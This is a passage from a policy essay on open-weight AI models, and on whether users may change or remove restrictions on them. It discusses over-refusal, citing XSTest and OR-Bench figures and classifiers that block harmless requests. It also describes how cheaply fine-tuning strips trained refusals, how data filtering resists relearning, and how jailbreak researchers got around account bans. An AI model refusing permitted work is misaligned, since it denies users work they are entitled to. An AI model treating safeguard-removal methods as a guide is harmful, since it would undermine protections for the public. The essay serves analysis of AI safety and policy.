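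Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, calls licences meaningless against sophisticated attackers who already operate outside the law. Licences work better on identifiable companies with legal departments. Moonshot requires large commercial users of Kimi K3 to get a separate licence (*China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race*, 2026). In August it was seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, but they suggest that the licence carries some weight, since three of the world's largest companies were discussing payment for a model they could download anyway.

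### Can a safeguard survive in the weights?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its trained refusals quite easily. A more promising idea is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

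The first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter approach removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. The milder approach used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5 percent. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

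The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

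The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas existing safeguards added after training give way within several hundred steps. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened those safeguards. A hospital that trained an open-weight model on its own records could therefore weaken such a safeguard without meaning to.

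This resistance is relative to the size of the attack. The researchers' four attempts took about 17 hours in total on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $4 per chip-hour, they would cost $136, or $34 each. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand a cheap attack on a small model, which the alternatives did not, but it doesn't show what a well-funded group could do to a large model.

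Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They suggest that a company hosting a model could use this ability to its advantage by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can connect it to any database, so nobody can limit that access to trusted users.

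Research in 2026 has not settled how much filtering achieves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats careful selection of training data as one of the best methods. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended filtering to models that work with proteins instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the *Deep Ignorance* result, arguing that the apparent resistance came from how the researchers represented the model and that filtering may add little or none. The dispute is about how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge, and both sides could accept that a filtered model starts out with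 less of it.

Biology is also well suited to filtering, because much of the worrying knowledge is in specialised documents. Finding flaws in software, however, takes the same skills as writing it, so a developer could hardly remove the first ability and keep the second. Hacking is the ability in recent open-weight models that most worries American officials.

Since a developer can't correct an open-weight release later, it should test beforehand what a hostile user could modify the model to do. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight release whose developer had reported such tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes in its tests and reported that the resulting models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The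 report still identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well safeguards for open-weight models work in practice.

### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had weighed action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of breaking export controls on Nvidia's chips.

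On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, American companies released their letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. They included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which sell access to their own hosted models. Many of the others had an obvious interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, cloud companies rent those chips out, and the delivery company DoorDash was already using Chinese models.

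Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without making anyone safer, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

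Amodei was right that a ban on business use would do little about criminals. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) noted that everybody outside the United States could also keep using the models. But some American politicians were worried instead that ordinary businesses were coming to depend on Chinese developers.

### The House chairs' report

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report in November, after a seven-month investigation, that compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American carriers kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to find than radio masts, because a company can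 download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

The companies' evidence supports some of this. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months.

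However, Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Alibaba therefore can't cut Airbnb off from the models Airbnb already has, but it does control the next version. The committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms. A company that depends on new versions has time to look for a replacement, although its old model will fall behind. The committee's warning that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect is stronger, because keeping the model on an American server doesn't remove that risk.

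The report also covers deliberate misuse. In September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

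If that comparison is correct, Anthropic's restrictions kept this level of hacking ability from the public for about five months. After that, anyone with the hardware could run a similar model without restrictions. The delay gave defenders time to repair flaws, but a developer of hosted models can't decide how long its restrictions will matter, since that depends on when someone else publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

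### What governments can still do

A government can't recall public weights, but it can put pressure on the companies and public bodies that use or distribute them.

A government can most easily restrict these models through procurement, because it needs no new power over anyone else to decide what it buys. The House report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The No Adversarial AI Act, an earlier bill from Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless they get special approval, MeriTalk reported.

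These measures can work on organisations that want to keep their contracts. But they restrict models by country of origin, so an agency would have to remove a harmless Chinese translation model and could keep a dangerous American one. A bill of materials seems more useful, since a hospital needs to know which model is inside a product before it can respond to a warning about that model.

Officials have also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Customers would learn that a company used Chinese models, but not whether a particular model was safe.

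Rules for hosts can reach more people. Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained to imitate hateful posts. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and Harris reports that it was still available elsewhere. A takedown makes a model harder to find, which will deter casual users but barely slow determined ones. The European Commission could likewise use its recall power to order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model, but the developer couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

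App stores have even less control. In early 2025, authorities in Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and new users there could no longer get it from app stores. Restricting the app served the aim of protecting privacy, because the app sent data to the company, but it did not affect people who had downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them privately.

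Sanctions punish the developer instead of the user. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, which makes it harder for the company to buy American technology. It still published a model that Americans can download. In October, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

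Liability can influence a developer before it publishes anything. Harris proposed making developers liable for negligence and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of their models, and thought it unclear at best whether anyone was liable under 2023 law. A company that expected to pay for a disaster would test its model more carefully. But a foreign developer without American assets could ignore a judgment, and a university that published a small research model could go bankrupt defending itself.

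### Is it better if nobody holds the switch?

Supporters of open weights see the loss of central control as a benefit. The industry letter argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June 2026 shutdown is the best evidence for this. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 because a single government wrote to the company, but a hospital in Canada with its own copy of an open model would have kept its access.

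Local control also helps people when a developer's safeguards block legitimate work. When hosted models refused to analyse an American model's attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff used GLM 5.2, made by Zhipu, which is on the American trade blacklist. Hosts and owners can also set limits that suit their own work. A children's hospital, for example, might add restrictions that its supplier hadn't considered.

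Open weights also let outsiders study how a model works and independently test its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues published their models for this purpose. Such testing would be much harder if a company controlled access.

However, publishing a model's weights can't be undone, while a developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later. This is a good reason to host a powerful new model first, even for someone who wants the weights to be public eventually.

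Wide access doesn't necessarily favour defenders either. The industry letter assumes that defenders with capable models will keep up with attackers. Amodei doubts this, especially in biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine took years to make and distribute. The balance is more even in software because a defender can repair a flaw in days, though a small hospital may be slow to install the repair. The House report describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

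Publishing weights spreads power less widely than its supporters suggest. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that open models only partly address the concentration of power, since people still need computing to train and run them. Three large servers, a trivial expense for Amazon, are a serious one for a clinic. Shevlane argued that having a copy of a model doesn't give anyone a say over how others use theirs.

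The balance between these arguments depends on the model. Local control is worth a lot for a model that summarises customer complaints, and the worst misuse is tolerable. But if a model could substantially help someone start a pandemic, the harm caused by a single careless or malicious owner could outweigh the benefits to all the others.

### Should responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that each party should answer for what it controls. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and supports open weights. Under this proposal, the developer would answer for training, testing and the decision to publish. A site that distributes models would answer for the information and security checks it provides, a business for the data and tools it connects to the model, and a user for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares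 this with road safety, in which carmakers, drivers and bars each have legal duties.

This works well for ordinary accidents. If the hospital lets an open model delete patient records without anyone's approval, the hospital made that choice and the developer could not have prevented it.

The principle should apply to the control a developer has when it makes a decision. Just before publishing a model's weights, the developer has full control and can foresee that it will soon have none, so it should answer for the foreseeable results of publishing. Buytaert's version allows for this by counting release as one of the developer's choices. Otherwise, the principle would reward developers for giving up control. A company that hosts a dangerous model would have a continuing responsibility because it can monitor and restrict the model, but if it published the weights, it could say that it no longer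 controlled what happened.

People who control a model may not know how their changes affect it. If a hospital retrains a model for a harmless purpose and unknowingly weakens a safeguard, it seems unfair to blame the hospital unless the developer had warned that this could happen and the hospital then failed to test the result. The person with the most control may also be an anonymous criminal whom nobody can find or make pay.

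Putting all the duties on deploying businesses could make products less safe. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model, published with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, in which a developer and a business that adapts its model each decide how much to invest in safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any rules the developer contributes 6 units and the business 4, for a total of 10. A new law then requires the business to make sure the finished product reaches 9. The developer can cut its contribution to 3, knowing that the business must make up the difference. The business raises its contribution to 6, and the total falls to 9, leaving the product less safe than before the law.

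The result is theoretical and doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. In the same model, well-chosen requirements on both companies could improve safety and sometimes leave both better off. That supports Buytaert's idea of giving each party its own duties, and it gives a reason not to exempt developers who publish their weights. A business can at least press the developer of a hosted model to fix it later, but after an open release the developer may have moved on.

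Buytaert sets two conditions for the rare case in which a government might block a release altogether. Publishing the model must make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with other tools, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition. Zhipu's later model comes closer to meeting it for cyberattacks. However, Buytaert means harm on the scale of mass casualties, and a model's skill at building attacks doesn't prove that it makes such harm much easier.

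The second condition is harder for most governments to meet. The US government could have stopped an American company from publishing a model like Kimi K3, but only the Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global, and include the Chinese government, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

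## Should users be able to change or remove restrictions?

An engineer who runs an open-weight model on a hospital's own servers can change its restrictions without asking anyone, but on a hosted model has to accept the limits that the developer and the hospital have set. Farmers, repair shops and hospitals have argued with manufacturers over a similar issue for years, because software inside a product lets its maker decide who may fix or alter it after the sale. Their "right to repair" campaign has produced laws, rulings and settlements on when an owner may override a maker's restriction.

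### How makers control what they have sold

When a sensor fails in a modern tractor, the machine may lose power until someone clears a fault code with the maker's software. John Deere long gave the full version of that software only to its authorised dealers. Some makers also use parts pairing, in which a product accepts a replacement part only after the maker's tool has registered it. This can prevent a repairer from combining two broken phones into one that works. Oregon banned parts pairing for many consumer electronics in 2024.

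In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes these locks harder to challenge by forbidding people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about pirated films and music, but the program that runs a tractor is also a copyrighted work, so a farmer who breaks the lock can violate the law without copying anything. The federal telecommunications agency, which the Copyright Office must consult, raised the concern that companies use such locks for purposes far beyond copyright, including hindering independent repair (NTIA 2024).

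Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is hurting lawful uses. An exemption lets an owner break the lock, but Section 1201 separately bans selling the tools for doing so, and the Librarian can't lift that ban. A farmer who can't program may therefore gain little from an exemption.

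The current round began in 2026. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Hospitals and independent technicians use that exemption to access the software of machines such as scanners. Two trade associations had challenged it in court and lost on 1 September, when the D.C. Circuit found it reasonable for the Librarian to treat such repairs as fair use, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026).

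Eight weeks later, the Office decided that this exemption needed a full review. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, describes the objections. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that servicing software and manuals are separate works from the software that runs the machine, and that makers license them separately. In support of the exemption, the service company Trimedx described a repair in which the locks forced it to choose between the manufacturer's inflated prices and an unusable device. The exemption stays in force until October 2027, so hospitals can keep relying on it during the review.

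The exemptions also differ in what they allow. Owners of cars and tractors may repair and modify them, whereas the medical exemption covers only diagnosis, maintenance and repair. It lets a hospital restore a scanner to the way it worked before, but not add new functions.

### Tractors and washing machines

The main American dispute over repair has moved from copyright to competition law. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle claims on behalf of more than 200,000 farmers, with no finding of wrongdoing, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). On 8 July it settled a separate case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* judged the second settlement far better for farmers, because earlier agreements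 had largely preserved the status quo.

The terms the FTC published require Deere to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years, "on fair and reasonable terms". These include software for clearing fault codes and pairing new parts. Deere must share any new tool it develops once more than half of its American dealers have it. The order gains the force of law when a judge signs it. It should help farmers more than an exemption does, because Deere has to supply a working tool, so farmers don't have to break a lock.

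EU law puts the burden on makers. Under a directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, makers of products such as washing machines, refrigerators and phones must offer to repair them at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has expired. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. Under Section 1201, by contrast, the lock is lawful until users prove that they need an exemption, and they have to apply for renewal every three years.

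### Repairing an engine without disabling its emissions controls

Some alterations hurt people other than the owner. A diesel truck without its emissions controls may be more powerful or cheaper to run, but everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. The US Clean Air Act therefore forbids people to disable these controls and companies to sell parts whose main effect is to defeat them. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners and garages had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about ten years. The extra pollution would equal that of more than 9 million ordinary trucks, or about 16 for each altered one.

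The Act still lets owners repair their engines. They can't permanently remove an emissions control, but they may switch one off if a repair requires it, provided they restore it to working order afterwards. The EPA confirmed in February 2026 that this applies to farm equipment. The FTC settlement also gives farmers the means to restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown without waiting for a dealer.

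Makers can't always be trusted to protect the public either. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption that would let car owners bypass software locks, because it feared owners would tamper with emissions controls. Two months later, it accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. The Librarian of Congress granted the exemption for cars that October, so the law now lets owners inspect the software but still forbids them to disable the emissions controls.

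### Whom does a restriction protect?

AI restrictions can be sorted in the same way, by asking who would suffer if a user removed them.

| Who benefits from the restriction | Example in a vehicle | Example in an AI model | Who should be able to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A seat-belt alarm | Guarded answers about risky sports or drug doses | An informed adult |
| Other people | Emissions controls | Refusing to write a cyberattack | Someone who has checked that the use is safe and authorised |
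| The maker's business | Repair software that only dealers can get | A ban on using the model to build a competitor | The user, unless the maker can justify the limit to an outsider |

The first row is harder to apply to AI than to cars, because the model may be talking to a child or to someone in crisis. A person who is thinking about suicide may be the most eager to turn off the protection. An adult's right to take risks justifies a setting that the adult can change at a calm moment, but it gives much less support to one that anyone can switch off in the middle of a conversation.

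Some restrictions, such as limits on distillation, belong in more than one row. Deere could likewise argue that its locks kept owners from tampering with emissions controls, although the locks also brought in money. One way to separate the motives is to look at who is already allowed to bypass the restriction. Deere's dealers could clear the codes and pair the parts, so the work was evidently not too dangerous to allow. If an AI developer relaxes a safeguard for any customer who pays enough, danger is probably not the reason for the safeguard. Safety is a more believable reason if the developer relaxes it only for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

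The rule on temporary repairs is also worth copying. For a few hours, while investigating a break-in, Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would read real attack commands. A developer could offer a verified victim an exception that expires after a day, and record every request. This would work better for a hosted model than for a truck, because the developer can restore the safeguard without relying on the owner.

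Emissions rules are a poor guide to enforcing AI restrictions. One altered truck does slight damage to everyone's air, so inspecting some trucks and fining some owners keeps the total down. That approach could work for spam or crude insults, but it would fail for help with a biological weapon because a single success could be a catastrophe.

### Can you repair something you don't own?

A Canadian parliamentary committee discussed whether people may bypass a technical lock on a physical device to make it work with other devices or programs. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, one witness thought that technical locks might usefully keep people from tampering with AI systems in ways that harm society, but called this "a very separate issue" from the committee's concern with secondary markets, competition and innovation.

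The same doubt applies to comparing AI with repair. That comparison works best for a model on the user's own machine. The owner has paid for the hardware, has a copy of the weights and can alter them without affecting anyone else's copy. Public weights usually have no technical lock, though the licence may forbid some changes. The owner is roughly like a driver who has the tools to alter their own car but must still obey laws against hurting other people.

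A model inside a product is an intermediate case. Suppose the hospital's scanner contains an AI model that marks suspicious shadows, and the maker has encrypted the weights. The hospital owns the machine, but Section 1201 probably protects the encryption. If the model stops working after an update, fixing it seems to count as repair. Retraining it to look for another disease is a modification, and a mistake could harm patients.

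Users of a hosted service own no part of it, though they may own the text they type. Changing a safeguard would mean changing the developer's system, which serves millions of other people, and the right to repair does not entitle users to do that. Customers are still entitled to what they paid for. If a classifier blocks a harmless request that the developer meant to allow, the service is faulty, and asking the developer to correct it is the closest a hosted user can come to repairing it.

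### The 2024 request to test AI systems

The Copyright Office considered hosted models in 2024. Jonathan Weiss had asked for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. The Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, wanted it to cover research on other harms, including discriminatory answers and sexual imagery. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research, and NTIA supported enabling it.

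The Register recommended refusing the exemption, although the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research socially important and finds that it would probably be fair use. Researchers had to show that they could do the work if Section 1201 didn't forbid it. The Register concluded that the companies' terms of service and power to close accounts stopped them, and an exemption from copyright law wouldn't change either of these.

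The Register examined three barriers that the researchers had described:

- Accounts. A password is a classic access control, and breaking into a login system could violate Section 1201. But the researchers were using valid passwords in ways that the terms forbade, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the question don't treat this as bypassing a lock.
- Rate limits. These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers mostly dealt with them by spacing out their requests, which is closer to compliance than to circumvention.
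- Safeguards. The law protects a measure that requires some information or process, such as a key, to gain access. Filters and trained refusals don't work like that, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt is text that the system handles in the same way as any other text.

The Register also doubted that trained refusals could count as an effective lock when harmless further training can weaken them by accident.

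The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) insisted that these barriers were "not theoretical", and the record supports that claim. The Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, so one research team left it out of its main study. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, twice banned a researcher who was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and lost those and his subscription fees too. But neither company threatened to sue under Section 1201. Even according to a paper the supporters cited, legal protection wouldn't prevent suspensions.

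The Librarian followed the Register's advice that October, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* nevertheless credited the ruling with reducing researchers' legal risk. If a jailbreak prompt doesn't bypass a lock in the legal sense, nobody needs an exemption to use one. A court could disagree, though, and the Register limited her findings to the evidence she had. She also said she wasn't approving of researchers who break the terms.

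The reasoning seems right. Deere needed a lock, and a law protecting the lock, because farmers had the tractors. The developer of a hosted model needs neither, since it can close a user's account. A law that helps users of hosted models would therefore have to limit what the developer may do to its customers, as the FTC order limits Deere.

The Register invited supporters to return with better evidence. The Office has sorted this round's 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, including captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair. Comment deadlines run from 7 December 2026 to 22 March 2027, and any new exemption would not take effect until October 2027. Until then, researchers who test AI systems for bias have the 2024 findings and the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which may not cover harms unrelated to security.

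### What "right to compute" laws restrain

Some American legislators want to protect users from the government instead of from the developer. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, covers the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources, including software and machine-learning systems. The state may restrict them only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, a standard close to strict scrutiny.

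A Montana hospital that runs an open-weight model could use the Act to challenge a state ban on such models. The state would have to explain why a narrower rule, perhaps one that forbade only certain uses, wouldn't be enough. Under the Act, compelling interests include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. The Act also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

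The Act does less than its name suggests. It binds Montana's state and local governments but can't override federal law, so it couldn't have stopped the export-control order of June 2026. It also doesn't bind private companies, which impose most of the restrictions people encounter day to day. A developer can still refuse anyone's request, and a cloud company can still refuse to rent anyone a server. The Act will probably mainly affect future state laws about models that people run themselves, and it could obstruct a sensible rule if legislators can't yet prove that the danger is real.

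### How often do models refuse wrongly?

A user who can't remove a restriction depends on its accuracy, and the public evidence on that is patchy. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. One asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the questions outright. In OR-Bench, a larger test of many models published in 2024, the models that were best at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

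Those models are old, and both tests deliberately use confusing questions, so the figures are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter. In a test cited by the Register, Nvidia's filtering software blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests and 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. The sample had only 200 requests, so the second range represents just a few mistakes.

Developers' recent announcements don't include enough information to tell how often restrictions block legitimate requests. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, it told users how much the classifier had improved but not how many wrongful blocks remained. An outside body could find out by having specialists judge a sample of blocked requests, with users' names removed. Until someone does this regularly, it will be hard to test either a developer's claim that it rarely makes mistakes or a user's suspicion that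 it often does.

### Notice, reasons and an appeal

Users could have several rights short of removing a restriction. The most basic is the right to know that a restriction applied. Anthropic at first denied this to people affected by Fable 5's hidden limits. Without notice, a user can't complain or look for another tool.

Telling users why a request was blocked is more difficult, because a precise explanation helps an attacker rewrite the request. A developer can name the subject of the rule, such as cybersecurity, without revealing which words triggered the classifier. It can also suggest a next step, such as applying for verified access. This gives honest users practical help while disclosing little that an attacker couldn't learn from a few experiments.

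The EU's Digital Services Act shows what an appeal could look like. When an online platform removes a user's post or suspends an account, it normally has to explain why. The user then has six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to an automated system. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. The European Commission reported that these bodies overturned about half of the platforms' decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025. This suggests that the platforms' own reviews had missed many errors, but not that half of all removals were mistaken, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong.

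The Act deals with what users publish, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot's refusals, which don't take down anything users have posted. Applying the same procedure to every blocked prompt would also be absurd, but reviewing only appeals would be manageable because few people would bother to make them. In the earlier example of a classifier that blocks 10,980 of a million requests, suppose that users contest 2 percent of the blocks and each review takes five minutes. That makes about 220 reviews and 18 hours of work. For a billion requests, the reviews would take roughly ten people working full-time for a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

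The harder problem is that a reviewer who reads only the prompt can't tell any better than the classifier whether the hospital authorised a test. Reviews of single refusals would therefore be most useful for finding patterns, such as a block on an ordinary cancer drug, that the developer could fix for everybody. An outside appeal matters more when a developer closes an account or rejects an application for verified access, because those decisions are much rarer, last longer and depend on evidence that the user can supply.

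### Access for people who test the models

Verified access could also do for researchers what the Copyright Office couldn't. But when a company chooses its own testers, it may choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI vets the members of its outside testing network and decides which of them to use, and that some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

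HackerOne has tried to fix this through contracts. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a standard under which a company authorises good-faith testing in advance and gives testers legal protection. This addresses the barrier the Register identified, since a company that has authorised the research can't reasonably treat it as a breach of its terms. However, the standard only helps if the company adopts it, and companies with something to hide have the least reason to do so.

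A stronger version would follow the Deere settlement, which bars Deere from reserving its repair tools for its chosen dealers. A regulator could require a developer to give qualified independent researchers the same access as the testers it commissions, subject to the same security checks. The developer could still reject applicants for failing those checks, but not merely for criticising the company.

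### Adding restrictions

Letting users add restrictions is much easier to justify than letting them remove restrictions, because a mistake mostly affects the person who made it. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 let parents link their account to a teenager's. Parents can then set hours when the teenager can't use the service, turn off voice or image generation, and reduce some kinds of sensitive content. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs that the teenager is in serious danger.

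The teenager can remove the link, but the parent then gets a notice. The controls also don't cover a second account or another company's chatbot. They work best in a family that has already agreed on the rules.

When parents set restrictions, they limit someone else's access, and a teenager may have a good reason to look for information that a parent would block, such as help with abuse at home. Parents, like deployers, should not be able to remove basic protections, such as access to safety information when a life is at risk. Adults who restrict their own accounts don't raise this concern. Someone recovering from a gambling addiction might want a model that won't discuss betting odds, and that restriction would be more useful if they had to wait before reversing it.

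### A say in the rules

A right of appeal helps a user who thinks the developer misapplied a rule, but not one who thinks the rule is wrong. Developers have experimented with asking the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it was less biased on nine measures than one trained on Anthropic's version and about as capable. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes participants favoured and rejected or postponed others.

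Both experiments showed that ordinary people can produce rules a developer can use, but gave them no authority, because the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Under the Copyright Office's more formal procedure, anyone can submit evidence and the Register has to respond to it in public. But the procedure favours organisations that can pay lawyers every three years, and the Office set aside one company's petition to renew the medical exemption because it consisted of two brief sentences.

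Public consultation can help decide how many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop one harmful one, since the public has as good a claim as any company to make that judgement. It can't establish whether a classifier will recognise a dangerous virus. A simple majority vote could also be unfair to small groups. Most people will never ask a model about toxins, so they lose nothing by voting for a broad block that would make the work of a few thousand toxicologists much harder. Those who run a consultation should therefore hear separately from the people a rule would restrict and the people it is meant to protect.

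Opinion polls show no clear favourite to make these decisions. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew also found in 2025 that 55 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That question covered all uses of AI, including those by employers and banks, so the result doesn't show that people want users to control a model's restrictions. Someone who wants protection from an employer's software may well want strangers' chatbots to have more restrictions.
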